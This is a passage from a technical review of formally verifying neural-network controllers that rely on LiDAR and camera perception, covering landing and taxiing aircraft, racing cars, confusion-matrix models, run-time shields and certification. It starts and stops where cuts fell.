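Ivanov and colleagues could not train a controller that tolerated the faults. Some robots have since been trained in simulators that include sensor faults. *Learning Agile Perceptive Traversal of Sparse 3D Structures for Humanoids* (2026) describes a simulated LiDAR that drops or corrupts 1 per cent of returns, freezes the whole frame with a probability of 10 per cent, and adds further errors at the edges of objects, with settings measured on the real sensor. Such training may make a robot sturdier, but it proves nothing about faults the simulator lacks, and losing 1 per cent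 of returns is a mild fault compared with losing 5 rays out of 21.

### What the tools can handle now

Verification tools have improved a good deal in the kinds of network they can handle. NNV 2.0, for example, now covers recurrent networks and networks that label every pixel of an image, according to the survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026). Progress on LiDAR input is harder to find. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* still used 21 rays for its simulated racing car in 2025, as did Geng and colleagues, who bound the perception error statistically.

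Several recent projects prove something narrower than safety around the whole turn. In *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation*, He, Huang and colleagues (2026) condense the scan to 20 distances and keep the network's layers to 26 neurons so that the verification tool can handle the network. For one state at a time, they compute every action the network could choose if each input were off by up to 0.01. They then check whether any of nine of those actions, including the extremes, would make the robot hit something before its next decision. This takes about 2.5 seconds per state, and they say it is not a proof of closed-loop safety.

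In their tests, collisions rose from 1.7 per cent of runs in simulation to 8 per cent on a physical robot, but the share of states that passed the verification check barely changed, from 99.1 to 99.2 per cent. A developer watching only the verification score would have missed this sim-to-real gap, the difference between how a system behaves in simulation and in the real world.

Corsi, Kim and Fox (2026), in *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety*, split the controller into two networks. The large one interprets the camera image and the written instruction, then passes a short list of numbers to the small one, which also receives 11 LiDAR distances and chooses the movement. They verify only the small network, against rules that forbid certain movements for certain readings, whatever the large network sends. In their indoor simulation, the tool certified 78.9 per cent of possible inputs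 in about 25 minutes. For the remaining inputs, a run-time check called a shield replaces any action that breaks the rules. A physical robot had no collisions in 18 runs with the shield and collided in 27.8 per cent of runs without it. Eighteen runs without a collision are still compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 15 per cent.

Corsi and colleagues need no equation for the rays because their rules are about sensor readings rather than walls, but they have to assume the readings are correct. If the sensor reports its maximum range for a shiny cabinet, the small network can obey every rule and still drive the robot into the cabinet.

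Another way to avoid the ray equations is to verify during the drive. Yang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Case Study*, had a simulated robot recompute its reachable set every 0.2 seconds and switch to a backup controller if the set touched an obstacle. Their network takes the robot's position and heading from separate localization software, so the proof assumes that software is accurate. Lin, Dutta and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios*, predict an F1/10 car's collisions as it drives and adjust the predictions' error margins as conditions change, but they also assume that the monitor has error-free data on the map, the car's state and the obstacles.

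Verifying all 1,081 rays may not be necessary. *Physics-Informed Reinforcement Learning of Spatial Density Velocity Potentials for Map-Free Racing* (2026) notes that earlier learned controllers in the F1/10 simulator used 20 rays, and that their developers saw no benefit from more. If 20 rays are enough, the limit of about 40 rays matters less than it seemed to in 2019, and the main unsolved problem is the difference between the modelled rays and the real ones.

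### Can a model of the world support a guarantee?

The uncovered runs illustrate a general objection to proofs about machines. Andrew Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), argues that a proof is about a system of symbols, and that the physical world is not one. He expects engineers to get, at most, guarantees about "rough approximations" of a system's behaviour over short periods. A proof that covers 7 seconds of driving in a hallway without reflections fits that description.

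Dickson's main example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used a formal tool to show that the landing software was free of certain internal faults. They proved nothing about the landing itself, and a broken transistor could still have ended the mission. Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about a fifth of the risk of failure in Mars missions to software, so even perfect software would leave the rest. He adds that a proof describes a design, and that somebody has to inspect the actual machine to know that it matches.

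He is arguing against researchers such as Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues. Their paper *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) proposes that developers of high-risk AI systems supply a world model (a mathematical description of how the system affects its surroundings), a safety specification, and a proof, or a bound on the probability, that the system meets the specification in that model. They anticipate the objection that the world is too complex to model, and reply in part that this objection applies to every safety method. Road testing, for example, assumes that future roads will resemble the test roads. A world model at least puts such assumptions in writing, where others can examine them.

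This reply is partly convincing in the hallway case. Anyone who reads the ray equations can see that they contain no term for reflection. The same assumption would be much harder to spot in a controller that had only done well in a simulator. But an explicit assumption can still be false, and writing this one down did not prevent the car from hitting the wall.

Dalrymple and colleagues also want the model to include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, a controller proved safe for n steps in the model is safe in the world with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For the 70 steps of an F1/10 run, an ε of 1 per cent guarantees only a 49 per cent chance of safety. To guarantee 99 per cent, the model must be wrong less than about once in 7,000 steps. For an hour of driving at ten steps a second, it must be wrong less than about once in 3.5 million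 steps.

Measuring ε also takes a sample of test drives, so the guarantee depends on the kind of evidence Dickson calls an estimate. Beside a reflective wall, the equations fail on nearly every pass, so ε is close to 1 and the formula gives no useful guarantee. The formula can also be far too pessimistic, since the TD3 controllers were safe in 54 of 60 uncovered runs even though the model was wrong.

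The alternative is a model broad enough to include the faults. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend this for people, whose behaviour nobody can predict. The model lists everything a person might do, and the proof must cover all of it. For the LiDAR, the model could let any five or fewer of the 21 rays vanish at each step, which allows 27,896 patterns per step. The tools would struggle with that number. More fundamentally, the statement to be proved is false for all four controllers tested, because each had already crashed in simulations with five missing rays. A model that included missing rays would have exposed the danger before anyone drove the car, but making the car safe would still have required a better controller or another sensor.

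Dalrymple and colleagues seem too generous about models of this kind. They grade world models from 0 to 5 by how much safety each would provide, and say that hand-written models would reach level 4 or 5, citing a 2020 paper by Ivanov and colleagues as an example for self-driving cars. Level 4 requires a proof that the model is a sound abstraction of physical law, meaning that it allows everything physics allows. A single reflected ray is enough to show that the F1/10 equations don't meet this requirement.

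The two sides are closer on cars than their titles suggest. Dickson expects formal methods to keep making vehicles safer, and his hardest cases are biological, such as predicting whether a new virus will harm people. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* accepts that assumptions may hold only part of the time, and asks for models that people or software can monitor while the system runs. Some of that monitoring would be easy in the hallway, because a reading of 5 metres between two neighbouring readings of 0.8 metres cannot have come from a flat wall. It would be much harder beside the turn, where a long reading between two short ones may be the way out.

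## An aircraft landing by camera, with images computed from geometry

A runway is a flat rectangle of known size, so it is one of the few outdoor scenes for which engineers can write down the sensor map h. In *NNLander-VeriF*, Santa Cruz and Shoukry (2022) calculated the landing camera's image from the aircraft's position, then verified a neural network that steers a simulated aircraft using only that image. Their approach is roughly the one the hallway study used for LiDAR rays.

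### From a runway corner to a pixel

The usual camera formula treats the lens as a pinhole. Light from a runway corner travels in a straight line through the hole and lands on the chip behind it. Let the corner be X metres to the right of the camera's axis, Y metres below it and Z metres ahead, and let f be the focal length, the distance from the hole to the chip. By similar triangles, the corner's image falls fX/Z to one side of the chip's centre and fY/Z above or below it. Dividing by the width p_w and height p_h of a pixel gives

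column = c₀ + f X / (p_w Z)

row = r₀ + f Y / (p_h Z)

where c₀ and r₀ mark the centre of the picture, and rows count downwards.

*Verification of Camera-Based Autonomous Systems*, by Habeeb, Deka and colleagues, uses an example camera with a 35-millimetre lens and a chip about 25.1 by 18.7 millimetres. The chip has 1,920 by 1,080 pixels, each 0.0131 millimetres wide and 0.0173 millimetres tall. Suppose this camera is on an aircraft 1,000 metres before the runway, 50 metres up and on the centreline, looking straight ahead. The runway is 40 metres wide, so its near right corner is at X = 20, Y = 50 and Z = 1,000. In the image, the corner appears 0.70 millimetres right of centre and 1.75 millimetres below it, or 53.6 and 101.2 pixels. Counting from zero at the top left, that is column 1,013, row 641.

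Moving the aircraft one metre to the right shifts this corner by 2.7 pixels, and climbing one metre shifts it by 2.0. Distance is the hardest quantity to read from the picture, because flying one metre forward shifts the corner by only about a tenth of a pixel. The aircraft covers almost ten metres before the corner drops by one row.

If the nose tips down by an angle θ, the coordinates have to be rotated before the division:

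Y′ = Y cos θ − Z sin θ

Z′ = Y sin θ + Z cos θ

One degree of tilt moves the corner up by 35 pixels, the same as losing about 17 metres of height, so a controller that used only this corner could not tell the two apart. It could do so by also using the corner at the far end of the runway, another 3,000 metres away, which moves by the same 35 pixels when the aircraft tilts but by only 9 when it loses 17 metres of height.

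### A camera written as a network

Ordinary network verifiers check properties such as whether the output stays within one range when each input stays within another. For a landing, the useful input ranges are ranges of position, but the controller's inputs are pixels. Santa Cruz and Shoukry therefore put a second network in front of the controller to turn position into an image. They calculated its weights from the geometry instead of training them. A standard verifier can then check the two networks as a single network from position to steering command.

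The main obstacle is the division by Z, because the networks are built from ReLUs, units that output max(x, 0), and can compute only piecewise linear functions. Santa Cruz and Shoukry do the division beforehand by changing how they describe the aircraft's position. They replace height, distance and tilt with the image coordinates of the two ends of a runway edge, (ζ₁, ζ₂) for the near end and (ζ₃, ζ₄) for the far end. They add a fifth number, ζ₅ = ζ₁ζ₄ − ζ₂ζ₃, so that the network never has to multiply two inputs.

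The picture has 16 by 16 pixels, each either 0 or 1, and shows only the two long edges of the runway. A pixel is 1 if an edge crosses any of its four borders. Two line segments cross when the ends of each lie on opposite sides of the other. For a border running from A to B, the near end of the runway edge is on one side or the other according to the sign of

O₁ = ζ₁(A_y − B_y) + ζ₂(B_x − A_x) + A_x B_y − A_y B_x

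O₂ is the same expression for the far end of the runway edge, and the signs of O₃ and O₄ show which side of the runway edge A and B are on. For a border from (8, 4) to (8, 5) and a runway edge from (6, 4.5) to (9, 4.5), O₁ = 2 and O₂ = −1, so the runway edge has an end on each side of the border. O₃ = −1.5 and O₄ = 1.5, so the border also has an end on each side of the runway edge, and the two cross.

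ReLUs can compute absolute values, because |x| = max(x, 0) + max(−x, 0). They can therefore compare the signs of a and b, because |a + b| − |a| − |b| is zero when the signs are the same and negative when they differ. Each pixel needs 68 ReLUs per runway edge, so drawing one edge in this tiny picture takes 17,408 ReLUs.

### What the landing proof covers

The controller has two layers of 128 neurons and was trained to imitate recorded landings. Every tenth of a second, it sets how fast the nose pitches up or down. The aircraft flies at a constant 25 metres a second and is already lined up with the runway.

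To check the closed control loop, Santa Cruz and Shoukry divide the space of picture coordinates into 16³ = 4,096 cubes. They compute the command at each cube's centre and assume that commands elsewhere in the cube differ from it by at most μ. This gives a finite list of possible transitions between cubes, and a search program checks whether any path leads to an unsafe state. They raise μ in stages to 1.1. A network verifier then checks for each cube that the combined network's output stays within μ of its value at the centre.

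Building and searching the list took between 2,000 and 7,000 seconds, depending on μ. The network check averaged 76 seconds per cube, which comes to about three and a half days for all 4,096. The published timings cover 100 random cubes and the first 500. Santa Cruz and Shoukry report that the controller was safe.

Here "safe" means only that the aircraft avoids a region around a single state, 800 metres along the runway axis and 200 metres up, with a pitch angle of one radian (57 degrees). The search looked 20 steps ahead, which is two seconds, or 50 metres of flight. The experiment did not test whether the aircraft "always lands before the end of the runway", which Santa Cruz and Shoukry give as an example of a property one might want to prove. A μ of 1.1 is also generous, since it lets the commanded pitch rate vary by 63 degrees a second either way within a cube. The experiment does show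 that an ordinary verifier can analyse a camera-driven loop once the camera is represented as a network.

The pictures contain no runway surface, painted markings, horizon or grass. According to Santa Cruz and Shoukry, the method also cannot represent noise in the image, and it needs more computation as the number of pixels rises.

### From two lines to whole scenes

Habeeb and colleagues instead group camera positions that produce the same picture. A digital picture changes only when some corner in the scene crosses from one pixel into the next. In the example above, one pixel at 1,000 metres corresponds to 37 centimetres of sideways movement and 49 centimetres of vertical movement. Each corner therefore stays in the same pixel throughout a small block of camera positions. Where the blocks for all the corners overlap, every position gives exactly the same picture.

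One run of the network then determines the command for the whole block. The program moves the block by that command, cuts the result into new blocks and repeats until every block has passed the obstacles or hit one. The procedure does not depend on the network's internal workings, and the answer is exact for the modelled scene. However, the number of blocks can grow exponentially with the number of steps. A second version merges blocks whose pictures differ but lead to the same command, enclosing them in one larger shape. This can produce collisions that no real path reaches, so the program traces each collision back to the start to check whether it is real.

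The method needs a list of coloured triangles that covers every surface in the scene. It assumes the drone is a single point that always faces the same way and always moves forward. The basic version worked in scenes of about 100 triangles. A realistic scene has far more corners, and each corner divides the blocks into smaller ones.

To handle such scenes, *Interval Image Abstraction for Verification of Camera-Based Autonomous Systems*, by Habeeb, D'Souza and colleagues, replaces exact images with "interval images". An interval image gives each pixel a range of red, green and blue values that covers everything the camera could see there from a region. In the paper's example, a red triangle stands about 10 metres away and a green one about 20. A pixel that the red triangle always covers stays exactly red, because the nearer surface hides the farther one. At the edge, a pixel may be red, green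 or white, so each of its three colour values can be anything from 0 to 255. That range also includes blue and black, which the camera would never see there.

A network verifier then finds every direction the controller could choose for any picture in those ranges, and the program follows each one. If one leads to a collision, the program splits the region that led there and tries again with tighter ranges. The method worked in scenes with tens of thousands of edges, again with a camera that can move but not turn.

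An interval image treats each pixel separately, so, as with the passing cloud described earlier, it includes combinations of pixels that never occur together. Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025), in *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations*, preserve some of the relationship between pixels. They cut the picture into parts that move separately, such as the two arms of a jointed pendulum, and rotate or shift each part according to the state. Each pixel's upper and lower limits are linear functions of those movements, so when the angle of an arm changes, the limits on all the pixels change together. The program then stacks the parts into one picture and carries the limits through the controller and the dynamics to the next reachable set.

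The tests used three standard simulated tasks: a pendulum, a pole balanced on a cart, and the jointed pendulum. For colour pictures of 100 by 100 pixels, bounding what the camera could see took 4, 17 and 26 seconds respectively. The reachable sets stayed useful for several steps and then widened. They tended to be looser for larger pictures, which may be partly because each picture size had its own controller. The method assumes that someone can divide the scene into parts and knows how each part moves, which is easy for a cart and a pole but much harder for a street.

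### Scenes rebuilt from photographs

Few real places have an existing 3D model made of triangles. Gaussian splatting builds a scene from photographs, as a cloud of soft blobs, each with a position, shape, colour and opacity. To draw an image, the software projects each blob onto it, calculates how strongly the blob covers each pixel, sorts the blobs by distance and blends their colours from front to back.

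*Abstract Rendering* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2025) carries out these steps for a whole range of camera positions and angles at once, and obtains a lowest and highest value for every pixel. Sorting the blobs by depth is particularly difficult because, when several could be in front, a crude bound counts each of them as the front one and adds up their colours until the pixel turns white. The method avoids sorting by comparing the blobs in pairs and dimming each one by those that may be in front of it.

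On scenes taken from the interval-image work, abstract rendering took 84 to 125 seconds for a range of positions, while the older method took 110 seconds to 29 minutes. Abstract rendering also allows the camera to turn. The two methods gave similar average bounds for small movements, but abstract rendering's bounds grew looser as the movements got larger.

The test closest to a landing used a simulated airport of about 878,000 blobs and pictures of 160 by 160 pixels. Li and colleagues first let the camera move by up to half a metre in each direction. The computation took 20 minutes and gave an average gap of 0.64 between a pixel's lowest and highest colour, where black and white are 1.73 apart. Random sampling of the same positions gave an average gap of 0.07. When they let the camera rotate about one axis by 0.001 radians (0.06 degrees), the computed gap was 0.40 and the sampled gap was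 0.02. Sampling can miss extremes, so the true gaps may be somewhat larger than the sampled ones, but most of the computed range is probably overestimation.

Cutting the range of positions into smaller pieces tightens the bounds slowly. For a scene with pine trees, going from 100 to 200 pieces reduced the average gap from 0.47 to 0.41 and increased the time from 48 to 82 minutes. An aircraft on approach travels half a metre in a few hundredths of a second, and its nose is rarely steady to within 0.06 degrees. Li and colleagues leave the closed loop to future work. Their bounds are sound for the cloud of blobs but do not cover the difference between the cloud and the place in the photographs.

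### An estimator built around its own error bound

The methods so far analyze what an already trained network might do. *Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models* (Santa Cruz, Elfar and Shoukry, 2026) instead trains a network in a way that also gives a bound on its error. The network estimates the camera's pose (its position and orientation) from a black-and-white picture of a flat object of known shape, such as a road sign or runway markings. A geometric renderer with calculated weights, similar to the one in NNLander-VeriF, generates the training pictures.

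They then test the network on a regular grid of poses. Any real pose lies close to a grid point, so its error can exceed the worst error on the grid only by as much as the picture and the estimate can change in between:

error ≤ (δ + η)(L_r L_n + 1) + ε

Here, η is the spacing of the grid and ε is the worst error found on it. L_r limits how fast the picture changes with the pose, and L_n limits how fast the estimate changes with the picture. δ is the greatest distance between two poses that no network could tell apart because they give identical pictures.

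The runway target was a 30 by 10 centimetre model, seen from 1.2 to 4 metres away. With a 50-millimetre grid, L_r = 1, L_n = 0.398, δ = 0 and ε = 1,963 millimetres, the bound on position error is 50 × 1.398 + 1,963 = 2,033 millimetres. The bound on orientation error is 31 degrees. A two-metre error at a range of four metres is too large for landing, but the proof adds only 7 centimetres of it. The rest is the trained network's worst error, so reducing that error would lower the bound by almost the same amount.

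The network's typical errors were much smaller, with a median of 13 centimetres and 2.5 degrees. A conventional method that matches the stripes to their known positions had a median error of 2.3 centimetres, but gave no usable answer for about a tenth of the pictures, whereas the network always gave one.

The constants δ and L_r are less firm than the formula suggests. The paper takes δ to be zero because no two of the 5.8 million grid poses produced the same picture, but some poses between grid points must produce identical pictures. Strictly speaking, no finite L_r exists, because a black-and-white picture changes in jumps and the pictures from two almost identical poses can differ by a whole pixel. The effect on the error is probably small, because the network is not very sensitive to single pixels. By the paper's rule for noise, n wrong pixels add L_n√n to the error, which is 4 millimetres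 for 100 pixels.

### What geometry leaves out

All these methods calculate where things appear in the image. How bright things look, and whether they are visible, depends on the environmental conditions e, which the formulas mostly hold fixed. The pinhole model has no lens, so it leaves out blur, flare and water drops. Runway markings can also wear away or be covered by tyre rubber or snow without any change in the geometry.

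Some effects of lighting and haze can be added to the geometric model by hand. The image transformations that Estornell and colleagues build on include a change of brightness and contrast, p′ = ψp + φ, where p is a pixel's original brightness and p′ is its new brightness, but they tested only movement. Suppose white paint has a brightness of 0.9 and tarmac 0.2, and haze gives ψ = 0.3 and φ = 0.5. The paint now has a brightness of 0.77 and the tarmac 0.56. If the software classifies every pixel above 0.5 as white, it can no longer distinguish the markings from the tarmac, even though the runway's corners are in the same place in the image. A threshold that adapts to each picture, such as the one Santa Cruz and colleagues use, would cope with uniform haze but could still fail when a shadow covers half the runway. Their guarantee excludes overall changes in lighting.

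Li and colleagues can also let the colours, positions and opacities of the blobs vary within limits. In one test, they varied the red in two trees, and the bounds contained every image they sampled. But each added variation widens the set of possible images, and someone still has to decide what range of colours a wet runway can have. Other researchers train the image generator on real photographs, or bound the perception error directly without modelling the images.

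How much a computed scene leaves out can partly be measured. Habeeb and colleagues cite track tests in which 93.3 per cent of the behaviours that were safe in simulation stayed safe on a real track, and 62.5 per cent of the unsafe ones could be reproduced there. Simulation is therefore a good way to find faults, but it is much weaker as support for a proof, because about one in fifteen of the behaviours that were safe in simulation was not safe on the track.

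### What aviation certification asks for

To help show that conventional flight software is fit to fly, developers trace each requirement to the code that meets it and to the tests that exercise that code. A trained network has no lines of code for finding a runway, so developers have to trace requirements to the training data instead.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) set out its expectations for machine learning in a 2024 concept paper, which covers systems that assist a human or work in a team with one. In November 2025, it opened a consultation on a first set of formal proposals. The industry standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE have been developing a joint standard for the process of building such systems, which SAE calls ARP6983 and EUROCAE calls ED-324.

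EASA's approach starts from the operational design domain, the conditions in which the system is designed and permitted to operate. For a landing camera, these would include distances, approach angles, runway types and markings, time of day and visibility. The developer then has to show that the training and test data are complete (they cover the whole domain) and representative (they resemble what the system will encounter in service).

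Each added condition multiplies the number of images needed to cover the domain. Six conditions, each divided into five ranges, give 15,625 combinations, and 20 images of each would make more than 300,000. Santa Cruz and colleagues cover position far more densely, with 5.8 million poses, but under only one kind of lighting.

LARD, a set of runway pictures that Ducoffe and colleagues released in 2023, has the same imbalance, though its pictures are more realistic. Most of them come from Google Earth. The software sets the virtual camera's position, so the pinhole equations give the runway's corners in each picture and nobody has to mark them by hand. This makes it easy to cover many airports, distances and angles. But Google Earth shows the ground mostly in clear daylight, so these pictures are weak evidence about fog or night. LARD also includes frames from videos of real landings, which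 people labelled by hand.

Testing alone cannot show that a vision-based landing system is safe enough. For large airliners, the target for a failure that would destroy the aircraft is about one in a billion flight hours. Habeeb and colleagues cite an estimate that demonstrating a comparable rate for cars, one death per billion hours, would take thirty billion miles of test driving.

Alternatively, the system can check each picture during the flight and reject those it was not built for, as Santa Cruz and colleagues describe. Their network estimates the pose, the renderer draws the target from every pose within the error bound, and the system accepts the camera's picture only if one of the drawings matches. For noise-free pictures, they prove that the check accepts exactly the pictures the target could have produced. If the check tolerates some noise, it still recognises every genuine target,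 but the proof no longer rules out accepting something else.

The amount of computation is a serious obstacle. With the constants used for the runway markings, the proof requires drawings less than a millimetre and less than a degree apart. The error bound is so wide that the search could cover much of the permitted region, which would need about 90 trillion drawings. At the paper's measured rate of 33 drawings a second, that would take almost 90,000 years. The demonstration with a real camera used a much smaller region and varied only three of the six pose coordinates.

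A rejected picture also leaves the aircraft without a position from the camera, so a pilot or another instrument has to take over. An airliner typically approaches at 70 metres a second, so it covers the last kilometre before the runway in 14 seconds.

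## An aircraft taxiing by camera, with perception replaced by a table of errors

*Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) studies TaxiNet, the neural network in an experimental Boeing system that steers an aircraft along a taxiway. It replaces the camera and the network with a table of how often the network misreads each position, so the analysis does not have to compute images. Analysing the resulting model takes a fraction of a second, however large the network is, but the model relies on assumptions about the errors that could easily fail in bad weather or low sun.

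### What TaxiNet does

TaxiNet takes a colour picture of 360 by 200 pixels and outputs two numbers. The cross-track error is the aircraft's distance in metres from the centre line, and the heading error is the angle in degrees between the aircraft and the line. On 11,108 test pictures, the network was wrong by an average of 1.2 metres and 7.9 degrees.

Boeing wanted two safety properties. The aircraft must never be more than 8 metres from the centre line, because it would then be off the taxiway, and it must never point more than 35 degrees away from the line, because it would then be hard to manoeuvre back.

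To keep the model small, Păsăreanu and colleagues divided the 16-metre width into five bands of 3.2 metres and the 70 degrees of heading into three bands of about 23 degrees (left, straight and right), giving 15 states. Their controller steers the aircraft straight, left or right. If the aircraft appears off to one side, the controller turns it back towards the line, unless it already appears to be heading that way. If the aircraft appears centred, the controller corrects any apparent heading error.

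The dynamics are equally simple. If a centred aircraft pointing straight ahead turns right, it moves one band to the right and points right. A left turn then straightens it, while another right turn counts as breaking the 35-degree limit.

### A table in place of the camera

A confusion matrix counts how often a network gives each answer for each true answer. Developers routinely make one when they test a classifier. TaxiNet's matrix for heading is below, with each row's percentages in brackets.

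| True heading | Read as left | Read as straight | Read as right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 2,010 (95.7%) | 91 (4.3%) | 0 |
| Straight | 2,139 (30.4%) | 4,748 (67.5%) | 148 (2.1%) |
| Right | 211 (10.7%) | 744 (37.7%) | 1,017 (51.6%) |

Păsăreanu and colleagues treat these percentages as probabilities. When the aircraft is actually pointing right, the model draws one of the three readings at random, and "left" has a 10.7 per cent chance. A second matrix does the same for position. The two matrices replace the sensor map h and the perception network, so the model represents the environmental conditions e only as randomness in the readings.

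Together, the matrices, the controller and the dynamics form a Markov chain, a set of states with a probability for each move between them that depends only on the current state. A probabilistic model checker calculates the exact probability that such a chain ever breaks a given rule, without simulating runs. Păsăreanu and colleagues used one called PRISM. Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray had already built a Markov chain from a confusion matrix in *Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications* (2021), for a car approaching a pedestrian on the pavement.

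### Two steps by hand

Suppose the aircraft starts centred and straight. It should carry on, but the controller will turn right if the network reads the picture as centred and heading left, or as left of the line and not heading right. The network reads a centred aircraft as centred 84.2 per cent of the time and as left of the line 1.0 per cent. The chance of a wrong right turn is therefore

0.842 × 0.304 + 0.010 × (0.675 + 0.304) = 0.266

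The aircraft is now in the next band to the right, pointing right. To break the heading limit, it has to turn right again. The network reads an aircraft in this band as centred 33.9 per cent of the time and as left of the line 0.1 per cent, so the chance of a second wrong turn is

0.339 × 0.107 + 0.001 × (0.377 + 0.107) = 0.037

Multiplying the two gives 0.0098. Two wrong left turns add only about five in a million, and an aircraft that goes straight at first cannot break the limit on the next step, so the total chance of a heading violation within two steps is 0.98 per cent. After three steps it is 1.7 per cent. An aircraft starting from the centre needs at least three steps to leave the taxiway, and the chance that it has done so after three is 0.9 per cent.

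Nearly all the heading risk comes from right turns, because the network recognises a left heading far more reliably than a right one. It classified 211 right-pointing aircraft as pointing left, and those errors account for almost all of the two-step risk. Păsăreanu and colleagues suggest that the camera's position may explain the difference between left and right. Their statement that the network makes no blatant errors, such as mistaking left of the line for right of it, is almost true of position, where this happened in eight pictures, but it is not true of heading.

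A risk of one per cent in two steps would be far too high for an aircraft in service, but Păsăreanu and colleagues describe the system as at an early stage. They say their industrial partner cared more about trends than exact probabilities. The partner began retraining the network after seeing the confusion matrices.

### Rejecting doubtful pictures

A run-time guard checks each picture during operation and discards those the network is likely to misread. Păsăreanu and colleagues built theirs from rules about the network's internal values. To find these rules, they ran the network on 5,554 other pictures and used a tool called Prophecy to identify patterns that appeared only when the output was wrong by more than 1 metre or 5 degrees. One rule, which sets limits on the values of seven neurons, matched 755 pictures, and the network was wrong on all of them.

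If a picture matches one of the selected rules, the system discards it and takes another. After ten rejections in a row, it hands over to a fail-safe such as the pilot. The guard accepted 82.1 per cent of the 11,108 test pictures. On these, the network put the heading in the right band 76 per cent of the time, up from 70 per cent on the full set. Accuracy on position rose less, from 62 to 66 per cent.

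The effect on safety is larger than one would expect from these figures. With the guard's matrices, the two-step chance of a heading violation falls from 0.98 to 0.43 per cent. The guard happens to remove many of the pictures that matter most, so the network now reads a right-pointing aircraft as pointing left only 4.8 per cent of the time, which one could not have learned from the overall accuracy.

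One assumption in the guard's model makes the guard look better than it would in practice. The model keeps the aircraft still while the system takes up to ten new pictures, whereas a real aircraft would keep rolling.

### How far to trust the probabilities

The percentages come from a finite sample, with 4,084 pictures of a centred aircraft but only 398 from the far left of the taxiway, where the network gave the right band a quarter of the time. Păsăreanu and colleagues therefore used a tool called FACT to compute confidence intervals for the chance of a violation. FACT replaces each percentage with an unknown, derives a large algebraic formula for that chance, and finds the formula's lowest and highest values across all percentages that fit the counts.

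The formula grows quickly with the number of steps, and FACT could not get past a horizon of four within two hours. In the published code, a horizon of four allows only three moves. PRISM, which used fixed percentages, took less than 0.1 seconds for a horizon of 30. Păsăreanu and colleagues say a short horizon is enough because the aircraft uses TaxiNet only between one waypoint and the next.

They got this far only by treating any misreading that never occurred in the data as impossible. In 2,101 pictures, the network never read a left-pointing aircraft as pointing right, but that is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1 in 700. They were able to include these unseen misreadings in one shorter calculation, and the interval barely changed.

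The bands cause a different kind of error. According to *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, the 2023 confidence intervals cover only the average error rate within each band. TaxiNet's "straight" band extends almost 12 degrees either way. If most of the test pictures in that band show an aircraft within a degree or two of the line, the average is weak evidence of the error rate at 11 degrees.

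The proposed remedy is to widen each band's interval by the amount the error rate changes across that band, estimated from a smooth curve fitted to all the data. The researchers tested this by having a car brake for an obstacle in the CARLA driving simulator, where 330 of 500 runs ended in a crash. They compared the crash rate with the predictions of several models. Models that used single percentages instead of intervals missed the true probability of stopping safely at every band width tested. Ordinary confidence intervals were good enough only when the bands were narrow, while the widened intervals always contained the true value.

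The bands also distort the aircraft's movement. In the model, an aircraft in the centre band with a "straight" heading stays in that band until it turns, but at a real angle of 10 degrees it would cross the whole 3.2-metre band in about 18 metres. The heading rule, by contrast, is too strict. An aircraft pointing 12 degrees right would have to turn another 23 degrees to break the limit, but the model treats any further right turn as a violation. The calculated risk could therefore be too low or too high, so the method is not strictly sound.

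### Taxiing somewhere new

Păsăreanu and colleagues explicitly assume that the test pictures are representative of what the camera will see and that the mix of pictures does not change over time. They leave tests under a variety of conditions for future work, so the matrices may describe only a few kinds of light and weather. Suppose a network misreads 5 per cent of pictures by day and 50 per cent at dusk. If a tenth of the test pictures were taken at dusk, the matrix gives an error rate of 9.5 per cent, far below the 50 per cent that an aircraft taxiing only at dusk would face.

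Changing the controller matters less, because a matrix gives the error rate for each true state separately. The matrix remains valid even if a new controller spends more time near the edge of the taxiway, at least if the bands are narrow. Scarbro and Mangal (2026), in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, distinguish this kind of change from what they call deployment shift, in which the error rates themselves change.

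Peper and colleagues try to measure whether such a change has happened. They start with an interval Markov decision process, a Markov chain in which each probability is a range and some moves can have several outcomes with no probability attached. A model checker searches for the least favourable combination of these probabilities and outcomes. The result is a guarantee that, with 95 per cent confidence in the data, for example, the chance of a successful run is at least some computed value.

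They then collect data in the new environment. For each small region of the state space, they calculate the probability, given the new data, that the true error rates there still fall within the original ranges. The model's score is the median of these probabilities over all regions.

They tested this on two tasks simpler than taxiing. In one, a simulated agent had to get within 2 units of a target whose position it could only estimate. The model had 576 regions with 200 estimates in each, and guaranteed at least a 69 per cent chance of success from the usual starting point. In four unchanged test environments, the score was between 0.65 and 0.78. In ten others, a constant bias of 2.45 to 3 units in the estimates cut the agent's actual success rate from 100 per cent to between 2.5 and 50 per cent, and the score was zero every time.

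This is an easy test, because a bias of 2.45 units is larger than the distance the agent was allowed to miss by. Peper and colleagues left out smaller biases because they could not say for certain whether these took the system outside the model, but those are the cases in which a developer would most need the check. The median is also a weak summary, since up to half the regions could fit the new data badly without lowering it much. Peper and colleagues chose it over the obvious alternative, the worst region's score, because that score is often low simply for lack of data.

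The guarantee depends heavily on the size of the regions. In one comparison on the same system, the guaranteed success rate was 3.6 per cent with regions 1 unit wide and 99.98 per cent with regions half as wide.

In the other task, a toy car had to rock back and forth to get up a hill, with a network estimating its position from noisy pictures. In the model, the car was guaranteed a 99.9 per cent chance of reaching the top within 200 steps, but the published result is for a car already moving at top speed and about four steps from the goal.

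Scarbro and Mangal use the ranges during the drive instead, in a shield that tracks where the aircraft might be and blocks any action that is not safe enough. In their worked example, a system is in one of two states, and the shield puts the probability of state 1 between 40 and 60 per cent. A reading then arrives that occurs 70 to 90 per cent of the time in state 1 and 20 to 40 per cent of the time in state 2. At worst, the new probability of state 1 is

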